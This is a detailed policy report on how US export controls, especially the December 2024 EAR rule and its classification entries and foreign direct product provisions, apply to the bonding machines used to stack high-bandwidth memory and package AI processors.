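# Export controls on chip-bonding equipment and the coordination they need among allied governments

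## What bonders do and why AI chips depend on them

A bonder is a machine that places a chip, or a whole wafer of chips, on another surface and joins the two. Chip plants build circuits on round silicon wafers, and packaging plants then cut the wafers into chips and connect them to each other and to a circuit board. Packaging was long cheaper and less demanding than making the chips, but AI processors have changed that because they process data faster than ordinary memory can supply it. Chipmakers therefore place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of thin memory chips, beside the processor. Bonders assemble both the stack and the package around it.

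Bonders have become an export control issue for the same reason. An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it ships certain goods abroad. In December 2024 the United States widened its controls on chipmaking equipment and HBM bound for China. But many of the leading bonder makers are in the Netherlands, Austria, Germany, Japan and South Korea, so controls on bonders depend heavily on what those governments do. Officials who must decide on a sale, or draft a rule that several countries could share, first need to know what each machine can build, because bonders differ greatly.

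### How each machine joins a chip

A flip-chip bonder handles chips that have solder bumps on one face. It picks a chip off the cut wafer, turns it over, dips the bumps in flux (a chemical that strips oxide from metal) and sets the chip down so that each bump meets a contact below. The joints form later, in a step called mass reflow, when an oven heats many assemblies at once and melts the solder. Because the bonder only places chips, it can work fast. The *Datacon 8800 FC QUANTUM advX*, made by the Dutch company Besi, places up to 10,000 chips an hour to within 4 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and Besi's *Datacon 8800 FC QUANTUM hS* can place 16,000 at the same accuracy. That accuracy is enough when the contacts are far apart. *Heterogeneous integration at scale* (Saroha, 2026), a survey by an analyst at the research firm Yole Group, puts standard flip chip at the coarse end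 of a roadmap whose scale starts above 60 micrometres.

The oven becomes a problem with finer bumps because it heats the chip and the substrate together, and the two expand by different amounts, which bends the assembly. A thermocompression (TC) bonder instead joins each chip as it places it. A heated tool presses the chip down, melts the solder under that one chip and cools again. The chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis explains that the substrate warps less because the heat comes from above. The pressure also keeps the gap under the chip even. Besi's *Datacon 8800 TC advanced* can heat its tool to 420 °C, at 200 degrees a second, and press with up to 250 newtons, about the weight of 25 kilograms. These steps take time, which limits the machine to at most 1,000 chips an hour.

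The closer together a chip's contacts are, the more accurately a bonder must place it. *Thermo-compression Bonding Assembly Technology* (2023), a slide deck from the TC bonder maker Kulicke & Soffa, calls for placement within 2 micrometres when contacts are 35 micrometres apart, centre to centre, and within 0.8 micrometres when they are 10 micrometres apart, because the gap between bumps is then only 4.5 micrometres. Flux also becomes a problem at that scale because its residue lodges in the narrow gaps, so Kulicke & Soffa's newer machines instead clean the metal with formic acid vapour just before contact.

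TC bonders on the market vary widely. The 8800 TC advanced places chips to within 2 micrometres. Besi's *9800 TC next* describes a newer machine that presses with 500 newtons, or 1,000 as an option, and DirectIndustry's catalogue entry, *Flip-chip die bonder 9800 TC next*, gives its accuracy as 0.5 to 0.8 micrometres. The catalogue lists it under flip-chip bonders, which shows the risk of relying on product names. The Korea Times' *SK hynix orders new equipment worth $28.7 mil. for next-gen HBM4* (2026) put the price of a typical TC bonder at around 3 billion won, or just under $2 million. Two-headed machines from the Singapore-based maker ASMPT cost about 4 billion won each, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025).

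*Hybrid Bonding at Scale* (2025), a brief on Applied Materials' technology that the analyst firm Futurum Research wrote and published and the equipment maker offers on its website, estimates that solder bumps stop shrinking usefully at a spacing of roughly 10 to 20 micrometres. A hybrid bonder uses no solder. Both surfaces carry copper pads surrounded by an insulator, and most of the work happens before they reach the bonder. Other machines polish each surface to a roughness below 0.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), leaving the copper slightly lower than the insulator. They cut the chips with plasma, which sheds less dust than a blade, then wash the surfaces and treat them with plasma so that they will stick. The bonder sets the chip down gently at room temperature, and the insulators adhere. An oven then heats a batch of wafers, which makes the copper expand to close the tiny gap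 and the pads fuse. NHanced Semiconductors' *Next-Generation Hybrid Bonding System* (2024), which announces the American packaging firm's first such machine, also describes the insulator bonding at room temperature and batch heating completing the electrical connections.

Dust is the main problem in hybrid bonding because even a small particle holds the two surfaces apart, whereas solder or underfill (the resin that fills the gap beneath a chip) can enclose it. Besi's *Datacon 8800 CHAMEO ultra plus AC* therefore keeps its working area at ISO 3, one of the strictest cleanliness grades. Kulicke & Soffa, which sells the rival method, has an interest in stressing this weakness, but the Applied Materials brief also lists surface treatment, defects and pad shape among the sources of yield loss.

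A price for the hybrid bonder alone is hard to find. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Completes 12-High Hybrid Bonding HBM Validation* (2026) gives a price of about 20 billion won ($15 million) for a production line that includes the bonder and Applied Materials' polishing and plasma tools, so the bonder alone must cost less.

| | Flip-chip bonder | TC bonder | Hybrid bonder (chip-to-wafer) |
|---|---|---|---|
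| Example | Besi 8800 FC QUANTUM advX | Besi 8800 TC advanced | Besi 8800 CHAMEO ultra plus AC |
| Contact spacing | roughly 60 µm and wider | typically 20–80 µm; makers aim for 10 µm | below 10 µm |
| Placement accuracy | 4 µm (3 µm as an option) | 2 µm; under 1 µm on newer machines | 0.1 µm |
| Heat | oven, after placement | tool at up to 420 °C | room temperature, then oven |
| Force | 2–50 N | 3–250 N; up to 1,000 N on newer machines | very low |
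| Chips per hour | up to 10,000 | up to 1,000 | up to 2,000, in a dry run |
| Price | not on the data sheet | 3–4 billion won ($2–2.6 million) | under 20 billion won ($15 million) |

The hybrid column describes chip-to-wafer machines, which place cut chips on a wafer one at a time, so a plant can test the chips first and place only the good ones. Wafer-to-wafer bonding joins two entire wafers face to face at once. This is quick, but the chips on both wafers must match in size and layout, and a bad chip on either wafer spoils the chip bonded to it. The two methods need different equipment. According to Saroha, wafer-to-wafer bonding is used in 2026 for camera sensors and flash memory, while chip-to-wafer bonding is used for optical parts and for processors that combine several small chips. The survey's outlook for 2031 lists HBM5, two generations after the present HBM4, under chip-to-wafer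 bonding, and a future form of three-dimensional DRAM under wafer-to-wafer bonding. A control that covered only wafer-to-wafer machines would therefore affect camera-sensor plants but miss the equipment that HBM is most likely to need.

### From memory wafer to AI processor

An HBM stack begins as wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, with added through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical metal connections that run through each chip and will link the layers. A standard wafer is 775 micrometres thick. A temporary wafer bonder fixes it to a carrier, and the plant then grinds the back of the wafer away until the ends of the TSVs show. For 16-layer HBM4, the South Korean memory maker SK hynix thins its chips to around 50 micrometres, according to *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling*, a Tom's Hardware report from the August 2026 Hot Chips conference.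 Silicon that thin curls easily, which is much of the reason stacking needs a special machine.

The plant then cuts the wafer and stacks 12 or 16 good chips on a base chip that handles communication with the processor. In current production, TC bonders do the stacking, whichever of the methods below the maker uses. The plant encloses the layers in a moulding compound and sends the finished stack to the company that packages the processor.

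There the stacks and the processor are placed side by side on an interposer, a thin slab with much finer wiring than a circuit board. The contacts are again small and close together, and Saroha lists interposer packages among the main uses of TC bonders. If the contacts are far enough apart, a precise flip-chip bonder and an oven can be used instead. The loaded interposer is then attached to a larger package substrate with coarser bumps, usually with a flip-chip bonder. Hybrid bonders are used when the processor is itself a stack of chips. Only a handful of products, including AMD's MI300 accelerator, were built that way when Raaijmakers (2025) interviewed Saroha for *Besi and ASMPT still far ahead in ever crowdier hybrid-bonding market*. A processor of that design, with its HBM, may depend on TC, flip-chip and hybrid bonders.

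HBM4 memory stacks can be no taller than 775 micrometres, a limit that shapes the whole market for bonders. In the last step of assembly, the packager grinds the processor and the memory stacks back to bare silicon before fitting a cold plate. The processor comes from a wafer 775 micrometres thick, so a taller stack would stick up above it. Jaesik Lee, a vice-president of package engineering at SK hynix America, gave this as the reason for the limit at Hot Chips. Adding layers to a stack therefore requires thinner chips and narrower gaps between them.

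### Mass reflow, and the wait for hybrid bonding

Memory makers fill those gaps in two ways. In the film method (TC-NCF, for non-conductive film), each chip carries a layer of adhesive film, and the TC bonder heats and presses each layer until the solder melts and the film sets. In mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF), the machine places all the layers, an oven melts all the solder in one pass, and a moulding compound then flows into the gaps. Saroha rates mass reflow as more productive and better at carrying heat away, but more sensitive to warped chips and worse at filling narrow gaps. TrendForce disagrees about warpage, which it describes as a fault of the film method that mass reflow fixes. Lee's talk supports Saroha more, since Lee said the main manufacturing challenge of the 16-layer stack was controlling warpage while filling gaps half as wide as before.

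In practice, mass reflow has not removed the need for TC bonders. SK hynix, the method's best-known user, ordered 44.2 billion won worth of TC bonders from the Korean maker Hanmi in June 2026, probably 15 machines, as The Korea Times reported. The ASMPT order of late 2025 was for seven more. TrendForce describes both methods as using heat and pressure through thermal compression, and Saroha classes mass reflow as a branch of TC bonding. Most likely, the TC bonder fixes each thin chip accurately in position and the oven does the final melting. It is unclear how well a memory maker could manage with a good flip-chip bonder instead, which complicates drawing a legal line between the two machines.

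SK hynix uses mass reflow for HBM4 and, as The Korea Times (2026) reported in June, for its 12-layer samples of the next version, HBM4E. Its two rivals, Samsung and the American company Micron, used the film method for their stacks through HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. Less is publicly known about exactly how each of them builds its HBM4 stacks.

All three have reason to consider hybrid bonding, which makes a stack shorter and cooler by removing the bumps. The expected date of adoption keeps changing. Samsung committed to hybrid bonding for HBM4 in May 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, while SK hynix kept it as a fallback. The Applied Materials brief that October forecast trial programmes between 2027 and 2029. In April 2026, TrendForce was still reporting an industry expectation that hybrid bonding would be adopted gradually from the second half of the year. By July, *Samsung, SK Hynix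 rethink hybrid bonding timeline for next-gen HBM* (Wang, 2026) reported that both Korean companies might take longer than expected.

*Hybrid Bonding Was HBM4's Headline Upgrade* (Zafar, 2026), citing a Korean press report, attributed the delay to JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards. JEDEC had already raised the height limit from 720 to 775 micrometres for HBM4 and was considering 825 to 900, with as much as 1,000 for HBM5. A taller stack has room for solder. Large customers such as Nvidia had also postponed their demand for more layers. By this account, hybrid bonding becomes unavoidable only with HBM5E, which will have too many connections for solder bumps. In August, *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* (Chiang, 2026) reported that cost and process control were threatening even its introduction with HBM5.

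Lee said at Hot Chips that SK hynix does not expect hybrid bonding to be ready for HBM4E, which leaves HBM5 at the earliest. This is the firmest evidence on timing because it came from a manufacturer speaking on the record about its own product. SK hynix is still preparing for the change, and has validated a 12-layer hybrid-bonded stack and reportedly ordered its first production line in March 2026. *SK hynix hybrid bonding push signals next phase of HBM packaging race* (Yu, 2026) shows that the company is also evaluating a hybrid bonder from the Korean firm Hanwha Semitech on one of its lines.

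Samsung may be ahead. *SK Hynix HBM Faces Bonding Setback Amid Micron Strike* (Hart, 2026) cites a claim that Samsung has already sent hybrid-bonded samples to customers, but nobody has confirmed which generation they are or how many layers they have, and samples can precede volume production by years. Micron's timing is even less clear. Hart credits the company with more than 180 hybrid-bonding patents, which are evidence of research but not of when production will start.

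HBM production will therefore continue to rely on TC bonders for some time. Saroha estimates 2025 sales at about $850 million for TC bonders and $150 million for chip-to-wafer hybrid bonders, and forecasts $1.3 billion and $600 million, respectively, for 2030. A control on hybrid bonders alone would affect some stacked processors now and HBM perhaps from HBM5 onwards, but not the memory in current AI accelerators.

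### Why a small failure rate matters in a tall stack

Memory makers are cautious because the risk of a failed bond compounds with each layer. If each layer bonds successfully with probability *p*, and bonds fail independently, a stack of *n* layers survives with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% success per bond, a 12-layer stack survives 88.6% of the time and a 16-layer stack 85.1%. At 99.9%, the 12-layer figure rises to 98.8%. Kulicke & Soffa puts typical TC yield at 99.8% or better, which would give at least 97.6% for 12 layers and 96.8% for 16. A plant with only 95% success per bond would lose nearly half of its 12-layer stacks, along with the good memory chips in them.

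The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is not quite true. A badly calibrated tool or a warped batch of chips will produce failures in clusters. Because one failure is enough to ruin a stack, clustering several in the same stack means that more stacks survive than the formula predicts for the same average success rate. The assumption is even less accurate for mass reflow, which heats all the layers at once.

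Bonding does not account for every loss, either. *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%* (Chen, 2026) reported reliability yields above 70% in Samsung's internal tests. If bonding were the only source of failure in a 12-layer stack, a 70% yield would imply a success rate of about 97.1% per bond. Faulty memory cells, cracked chips and bad TSVs surely cause some of the failures, so the true rate per bond is probably higher. The same caution applies when using the yield of a Chinese memory maker's finished stacks to estimate how well it bonds its chips.

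If export controls keep a buyer from getting the best bonders, it may still be able to build HBM with worse ones, but at a lower yield and a higher cost per stack. Both effects grow with every layer.

### What a licence requirement can attach to

Governments have three main ways of deciding which sales need a licence. One is a list-based control, which covers products that meet a technical description and applies to any buyer in the destinations the rule covers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, keeps such a list as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Exporters can often use a data sheet to check whether a product is covered, which makes this kind of control comparatively easy to apply, but coverage depends on the technical thresholds the drafters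 choose. For example, a hypothetical entry for TC bonders accurate to 1 micrometre or better would cover Besi's 9800 TC next but not its 8800 TC advanced, which Besi offers for chips with TSVs, the feature that HBM relies on.

An end-user control restricts exports to named parties. The best-known American example is the Entity List, which names organisations to which exports need a licence. It can stop a listed company from getting even a plain flip-chip bonder, while unlisted companies can still buy the same machine freely. It is weak against buyers who are not on the list, such as a new subsidiary or a trading firm that buys for a listed company.

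An end-use control applies because of what the buyer will do with the machine, such as making a certain class of advanced chip. It can cover equipment that appears on no list and buyers whom no government has named. It is also the most demanding control for the exporter, whose duty usually depends on what it knows or has reason to know about the buyer's plans. A TC bonder that stacks HBM can also assemble other packages, so the order form alone may not show how the machine will be used. The exporter has to ask about the production line, the product and the customer behind the order. These controls overlap, and a sale allowed under one may still need a licence under another.

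## Classifying a bonder under the December 2024 U.S. rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) changed the U.S. control list for chipmaking tools in many places but created no entry for bonders. It took effect on 2 December 2024, and exporters had until 31 December to comply with the equipment entries. BIS added two such entries, 3B993 and 3B994, and neither lists a machine that joins chips or wafers. Bonders remain in an older entry, 3B991, if they are on the list at all. BIS controls 3B991 equipment only for anti-terrorism reasons, which do not by themselves require a licence for China.

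Whether a bonder is in 3B991 or off the list still matters because, under the same rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over some foreign-made tools bound for Footnote 5 entities, organisations on the Entity List that BIS ties to advanced chip production. This jurisdiction can cover most equipment in 3B991, but not a tool that no listed entry describes.

### Where assembly machines sit on the list

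An exporter starts with the strictest entry, 3B001, and works down. 3B001 includes tools that BIS regards as exclusive to advanced chips or designed specifically for them, and these need a licence for every buyer in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of countries under a U.S. arms embargo, including China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026). 3B993 and 3B994 cover tools that help to make advanced chips but also have legitimate uses in older plants, so BIS chose not to require a licence for whole countries.

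If none of those entries describes the machine, the exporter checks 3B991, whose heading BIS reworded to exclude anything in the stricter entries. A product that is subject to the EAR but is not on the list is classified as EAR99, according to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (2026).

3B993 lists equipment for ion implantation (firing atoms into silicon to change its electrical behaviour), etching, deposition, lithography, annealing, cleaning and inspection. 3B994 covers only certain ion implanters and optical measuring tools. All of this equipment processes or inspects the wafer itself.

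Machines that assemble integrated circuits appear in 3B991.b.3. Leaving aside a paragraph on machines that seal lids onto ceramic packages, two paragraphs could describe a bonder:

- **3B991.b.3.a, the hybrid-circuit paragraph,** covers computer-controlled die bonders ("die" is the trade's word for a cut chip). The machine must be "specially designed" for "hybrid integrated circuits", have a stage that travels more than 37.5 by 37.5 millimetres, and place chips with an accuracy finer than 10 micrometres. It has to meet every condition.
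- **3B991.b.3.b, the multiple-bond paragraph,** covers computer-controlled machines that produce several bonds in one operation. It gives beam lead bonders, chip carrier bonders and tape bonders as examples.

The only change to 3B991 that BIS describes is the new heading. But the published rule reprints the entire entry, so anyone who searches it for "bonder" will find a match and may mistake an old control for a new one.

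### "Hybrid integrated circuit" does not mean hybrid bonding

In hybrid bonding, the word "hybrid" refers to the joint, which combines copper with an insulator. In a hybrid integrated circuit, the same word refers to the product, which combines chips with each other or with parts such as resistors and capacitors. A machine that assembles hybrid circuits with solder or glue can be unable to join copper pads directly. An old die bonder for sensor modules might therefore match 3B991.b.3.a but be useless for AI processors.

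The paragraph is not easy to apply because it uses "hybrid integrated circuit" more broadly than the traditional meaning, a small module with bare chips and other components on a ceramic base. The double quotation marks around the term signal a definition in Part 772 of the EAR, according to eCFR. That definition covers any combination of integrated circuits that performs a specific function and contains at least one unpackaged chip, if the parts are connected by typical chip production methods and the whole can be replaced as a unit but not normally taken apart. An HBM stack arguably meets each condition, and so does a processor with HBM beside it on an interposer.

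The plain words of the definition favour the broad reading, but there is a reasonable argument for a narrower one. A 2001 edition of the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* names hybrid and multichip integrated circuits as separate types, which suggests that containing several chips is not enough to make a product a hybrid circuit. BIS also used the term "multi-chip" in a new software entry in December 2024, with a note that it includes chiplets, the small chips that make up some modern processors. It could have used that term in the bonder paragraph but left "hybrid integrated circuits" there. However, the categories could still overlap despite their separate names.

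Even on the broad reading, the bonder must be "specially designed" for hybrid circuits. That is easier to show for a machine built to stack memory than for a general flip-chip bonder, which a plant may use mostly for single-chip packages.

The other conditions exclude very few bonders. A bonder that works across a 300-millimetre wafer easily exceeds the travel threshold. Besi's flip-chip, TC and hybrid bonders all meet the accuracy condition, so the paragraph treats an ordinary flip-chip bonder the same as a hybrid bonder that is 40 times more accurate.

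### Each bonder against the wording

Most bonders more likely fall under the multiple-bond paragraph, because it has no accuracy threshold and doesn't mention hybrid circuits. The classifications below are based solely on the rule's wording, and only the one for the thermocompression (TC) bonder is clear.

| Machine | Hybrid-circuit paragraph (3B991.b.3.a) | Multiple-bond paragraph (3B991.b.3.b) | Likely class |
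|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-chip bonder | only if specially designed for hybrid circuits | weak fit | 3B991 or EAR99 |
| TC bonder | arguable | good fit | 3B991 |
| Hybrid bonder (chip-to-wafer) | arguable | arguable | probably 3B991 |
| Wafer-to-wafer bonder | no | arguable | probably 3B991 |
| Temporary wafer bonder | no | poor fit | uncertain, perhaps EAR99 |

A bonder's classification depends heavily on the meaning of "bond", which the entry does not define. It could mean the joint between one pair of contacts, or the joint between a whole chip and the surface beneath it. The examples fit the first meaning better. A tape bonder joins a chip's contacts to metal leads on a tape, often all at once, whereas a wire bonder attaches one wire at a time.

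A TC bonder is close to those examples because it melts all the solder bumps under a chip in one press. It belongs in 3B991.b.3.b regardless of one's view of hybrid circuits. In SK hynix's mass reflow process, an oven probably does the final melting, but this should not change the result because classification under that paragraph depends on what the machine can do, not on how one customer uses it.

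With a plain flip-chip bonder, the solder joints form later in an oven, so it is hard to argue that the bonder produces them. If the bonder is also not specially designed for hybrid circuits, it may be classified as EAR99.

The chip-to-wafer hybrid bonder, the most advanced type, is harder to classify than a TC bonder. It bonds only the insulators, and the copper pads fuse later, in the oven. A maker could argue that its machine forms one bond per chip and none of the electrical connections. BIS could answer that placing the chip begins a bond across the whole surface and that the oven only completes it. BIS's answer seems stronger because the insulator bond already holds the chip in place, but the rule's wording does not settle the question.

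A wafer-to-wafer machine handles no cut chips, so it is not a die bonder and the hybrid-circuit paragraph does not apply. It does join all the chips on two wafers in one operation, so it fits the multiple-bond paragraph if "bond" means a joined chip. If "bond" means an electrical connection, the same question about the oven arises for a wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonder. An exporter might also argue that joining whole wafers is part of fabricating them and is not "assembly", the word that introduces 3B991.b.3. Selling to a maker of camera sensors would not take the machine out of 3B991.b, because a note extends that paragraph to equipment for imaging devices.

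Temporary wafer bonders, which hold a memory wafer on a carrier during grinding, match the rule's wording less closely. They make a single adhesive joint that the plant later undoes. Entry 3B991.b.1.k covers some surface-finishing equipment for the backs of wafers thinner than 100 micrometres. HBM wafers are that thin, but a temporary bonder only supports the wafer while another machine does the finishing.

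The more convincing reading of 3B991 is that it covers only the equipment described in the paragraphs beneath its heading. Those paragraphs contain many thresholds, such as the 10-micrometre limit, which would serve no purpose if the heading alone covered every bonder. The broader reading, which would remove all these doubts, is still possible because the heading refers broadly to equipment for manufacturing electronic components and, unlike the heading of 3B992, the neighbouring entry for test equipment, does not refer to a list of items. An exporter who relies on the narrower reading to treat a bonder as EAR99 therefore takes a risk.

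The maker's own ECCN is a sensible place to start, because the maker knows what it designed the machine to do. But the code is usually the maker's own judgement, which does not bind BIS. A licensing officer should ask which paragraph the maker relied on, since "3B991" could refer to the hybrid-circuit paragraph, the multiple-bond paragraph or the heading. If a sale depends on the classification, the exporter can ask BIS for a formal one.

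The machines used alongside a bonder need their own classification, and some may face a stricter control than the bonder. 3B993.p.3 covers equipment designed for dry removal of surface oxide before a later step, or for dry surface decontamination, and a note excludes only deposition equipment. The paragraph could cover some of the plasma tools that clean wafers before hybrid bonding, although BIS discusses it as a control on chip fabrication. Polishing machines are less likely to be listed, because a note to 3B991.b.1.k excludes single-side polishing equipment.

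### The packaging steps that BIS did list

BIS put much stricter controls on the steps before and after bonding. For an HBM stack, the first of these is etching the holes that will become TSVs. 3B001.c.4 covers equipment designed for this work if it meets three conditions:

- it removes silicon faster than 7 micrometres a minute;
- the depth of the holes varies by no more than 2% across the wafer;
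- it can make holes at least 10 times as deep as they are wide.

A hole 50 micrometres deep can be at most 5 micrometres wide to reach the 10:1 depth-to-width ratio. Etching it at the threshold speed would take about seven minutes. BIS believes the ratio separates advanced packaging from older processes, and chose the speed and uniformity limits because volume production depends on both.

After grinding, a different etcher removes silicon from the back of the wafer to expose the vias. BIS gave HBM as an example of a product that needs this "reveal etch". 3B001.c.3 covers reveal etchers that have at least two independent radio-frequency power sources and two independent gas sources, can compensate for uneven grinding, and can detect when they have reached the vias. Unlike the paragraph on TSV etching, it sets no speed or uniformity threshold. Tools covered by either paragraph need a licence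 for export to any buyer in China.

The next step is stacking, and the only entry on the list for it is 3B991. But the finished stack is strictly controlled under 3A090.c, which covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" (the memory's bandwidth divided by the area of the stack or package) above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. For a stack with a footprint of 100 square millimetres, the threshold is 200 gigabytes per second. According to BIS, every HBM stack in production in December 2024 exceeded the threshold. BIS chose density over total bandwidth so that a chipmaker could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks.

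A base chip at the bottom does not remove a memory stack from 3A090.c. If the memory is already in the same package as a processor and the package's main function is processing, the exporter classifies the package under the entries for processors instead.

BIS also wrote a licence exception, a standing permission to ship without an individual licence. Its conditions control packaging by tracking memory through the plant, and they place no limits on the plant's bonders. The exception allows some HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre to go to packaging plants in China. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a close partner country, and the company that designed the final product must buy the memory directly. If the packaging plant belongs to a company from outside the United States and its partners, it must send the finished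 packages back to the exporter, which checks that they contain as many memory units as it shipped. If the counts differ by more than 1%, the exporter must stop shipping until it resolves the discrepancy, and if it cannot, it must report to BIS within 60 days. The packages must also stay below the performance thresholds for restricted processors.

The list also includes design software. 3D992.b covers programs for integrating several chips into one product if they offer floor planning (deciding where each part goes) and let engineers design or simulate the chip and package together. BIS described its target more narrowly, as software that handles complex three-dimensional layouts and runs advanced simulations of signal loss and interference, but the entry contains neither limit. Exporters have to follow the entry, so a fairly simple packaging program could need a licence for China while a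 TC bonder does not.

A Chinese company could get the HBM for a processor by buying it finished or by stacking the memory in China. 3A090.c blocks the first route, and a control on bonders would make the second harder. BIS was aware of the second route. In the same rule, it rewrote its definition of advanced DRAM, partly because manufacturers could raise memory density by stacking chips without crossing the old limit. BIS did not explain, in its published reasons for the new equipment entries, why it left out the machines that do the stacking.

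### In what sense the rule "covers" bonders

The December 2024 rule covers some sales of bonders to Footnote 5 entities. A foreign-made bonder that fits 3B991 can come under U.S. jurisdiction when one of those companies is involved, subject to further conditions and to exemptions for certain supplier countries. For other buyers in China, the rule did not create a licence requirement based on a bonder's classification. A sale to them may still need a licence because of the buyer or the intended use, but so may sales of many products that the rule does not cover.

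For example, a TSV etcher that meets the thresholds in 3B001.c.4 needs a licence for every Chinese buyer, but a TC bonder that stacks the resulting chips on the same HBM line does not, even if it is accurate to less than a micrometre.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Later amendments have concentrated on processors, computing power and the companies that make and package chips. A follow-up rule (Federal Register, 2025) took effect on 16 January 2025. It added a note to 3A090.a, the paragraph for the most powerful processors, and extended the deadline for comments on the December rule to 14 March. Under the note, chip fabricators and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre processors unless they can show otherwise. One test is the number of transistors in the finished package, and the limit can depend on whether the package contains HBM.

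BIS has also extended the headings of 3B993 and 3B994 to cover specially designed components and accessories, and added a lithography paragraph, 3B001.f.6. The HBM threshold was still 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre in the eCFR as of August 2026.

The newest amendment, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts the supply of chips to overseas data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and adds licence requirements for advanced chips bound for five more countries. It also gives fabricators and packagers fewer ways to overcome the presumption about logic chips. The bureau's summary of the rule mentions packaging companies but not packaging machines.

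An exporter should check the wording of 3B991.b.3, 3B993 and 3B994 on the day a bonder ships, even if the maker assigned its ECCN only a few months earlier. BIS said in 2024 that it would continually evaluate whether 3B994 needed additions, and a summary of an amendment may omit some of the paragraphs that changed.

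## Deciding whether a sale needs a U.S. licence

A bonder in 3B991 may go to one Chinese buyer without a U.S. licence and need one for another. The answer can also change with the seller, even when the machine and the buyer stay the same. An exporter or licensing officer can work through a sale in this order:

1. Is the machine subject to the EAR, meaning that the United States claims jurisdiction over it?
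2. Who is the buyer, and who else takes part in the sale?
3. What will the buyer use the machine for?
4. From which country will it ship?
5. Where are the seller and its ultimate parent company based?

A machine made in the United States stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes. A foreign-made bonder usually becomes subject to the EAR because of who is buying it, so the exporter often has to answer the first two questions together.

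### When the United States claims a foreign-made bonder

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security created two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with U.S. technology, software or tools. One of them, the equipment rule in section 734.9(k) of the EAR, covers sales to any buyer in China, but only of the most strictly controlled tools. These include the etchers that cut TSVs but nothing in 3B991, so the rule does not cover bonders.

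The Footnote 5 rule, in section 734.9(e)(3), does reach them. A sale has to meet both a product test and a buyer test. For the product test, the machine must first be in 3B991 or one of several other listed entries, so an EAR99 bonder is outside the rule. A listed bonder then has to meet just one of these conditions:

- it is the direct product of certain U.S.-controlled technology or software, as when a maker builds it from controlled U.S. engineering data;
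- the factory that built it, or a major component of that factory, is itself the direct product of certain U.S. technology or software;
- it contains something that came from a factory of that kind.

Almost all equipment meets the third condition, because containing a single computer chip is enough. For this purpose, making a chip includes testing and packaging it, so a U.S.-derived tool used at any stage counts. BIS concluded from supply-chain data that such tools are common enough in chip plants to presume that every chip has passed through at least one. In its guidance to exporters, BIS therefore treats any chip in a listed tool as a red flag (number 26), a warning sign that the seller must resolve before shipping.

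A seller could resolve the red flag by proving that no chip in the machine was made with a U.S.-derived tool, but few sellers could trace every chip in a modern bonder's cameras, motor controllers and computer. It is therefore safer to assume that every foreign-made bonder in 3B991 meets the product test.

A sale meets the buyer test if the seller knows or has reason to know either that a Footnote 5 entity is a party to any transaction involving the machine (for example, as purchaser, consignee or end user) or that the product will become part of equipment that such an entity makes, buys or orders. The second condition matters more to suppliers of bonder parts than to bonder makers.

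The test may not cover outsourcing. A Footnote 5 chipmaker could send memory wafers to an unlisted packaging company, which buys a bonder and stacks the chips. The chipmaker would not be a party to the bonder sale, and the bonder would not become part of anything the chipmaker orders. The sale therefore seems to be outside U.S. jurisdiction under the rule's wording, unless the chipmaker is the real purchaser or user of the bonder.

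### The shipping country and the seller's parent

A foreign-made bonder can be subject to the EAR and still need no licence. The licence requirements for the Footnote 5 rule are in section 744.11(a)(2)(v)(A). They apply to a 3B991 bonder in only two situations:

- The bonder ships from a country outside Country Group A:5, a list of close U.S. partners, and the exporter or its ultimate parent is based in a country that Supplement No. 4 to Part 742 does not name.
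- The bonder changes hands within the listed buyer's own country, and the ultimate parent of the company handing it over is based in a country that Supplement 4 does not name.

The section's other requirements apply only to tools in 3B993.

Supplement 4 names 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Austria, Germany and Japan. It omits South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and the United States. The supplement was still part of the regulations in March 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*. Country Group A:5, a different list, includes the five supplier countries (the Netherlands, Austria, Germany, Japan and South Korea) but not Singapore or Malaysia.

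The table shows whether a 3B991 bonder bound for a Footnote 5 entity in China needs a licence under this section.

| Seller's ultimate parent | Ships from an A:5 country | Ships from Singapore or Malaysia | Changes hands inside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a Supplement 4 country, such as the Netherlands or Japan | no | no, but arguable if a local subsidiary is the exporter | no |
| Elsewhere, such as South Korea, Singapore or China | no | yes | yes |

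A company from any of the five main supplier countries therefore needs no U.S. licence under this rule to ship a bonder directly from its home country to a Footnote 5 entity, but its own government may still require a licence.

South Korea's position is weaker than that of the other four. A Korean maker loses the benefit if it ships from a plant in Southeast Asia or sells from stock in China, whereas a Japanese maker generally keeps it. The benefit also depends on South Korea staying in A:5. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips that it might downgrade countries that tolerate evasion of that rule. It did not single out South Korea, but the warning shows that membership of a country group can change.

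The wording is unclear for a Dutch group that exports through a Malaysian subsidiary. A licence requirement applies to an exporter that "is headquartered or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered" outside the Supplement 4 countries. The subsidiary is based outside them, so on a literal reading it needs a licence. But the next paragraph sets a lighter requirement, limited to 3B993 tools, for exporters whose ultimate parent is in a Supplement 4 country. That paragraph would have no effect on such a subsidiary if the stricter one also applied. Applying only the lighter requirement therefore fits the rule's structure better, but a company with a large order at stake should ask BIS.

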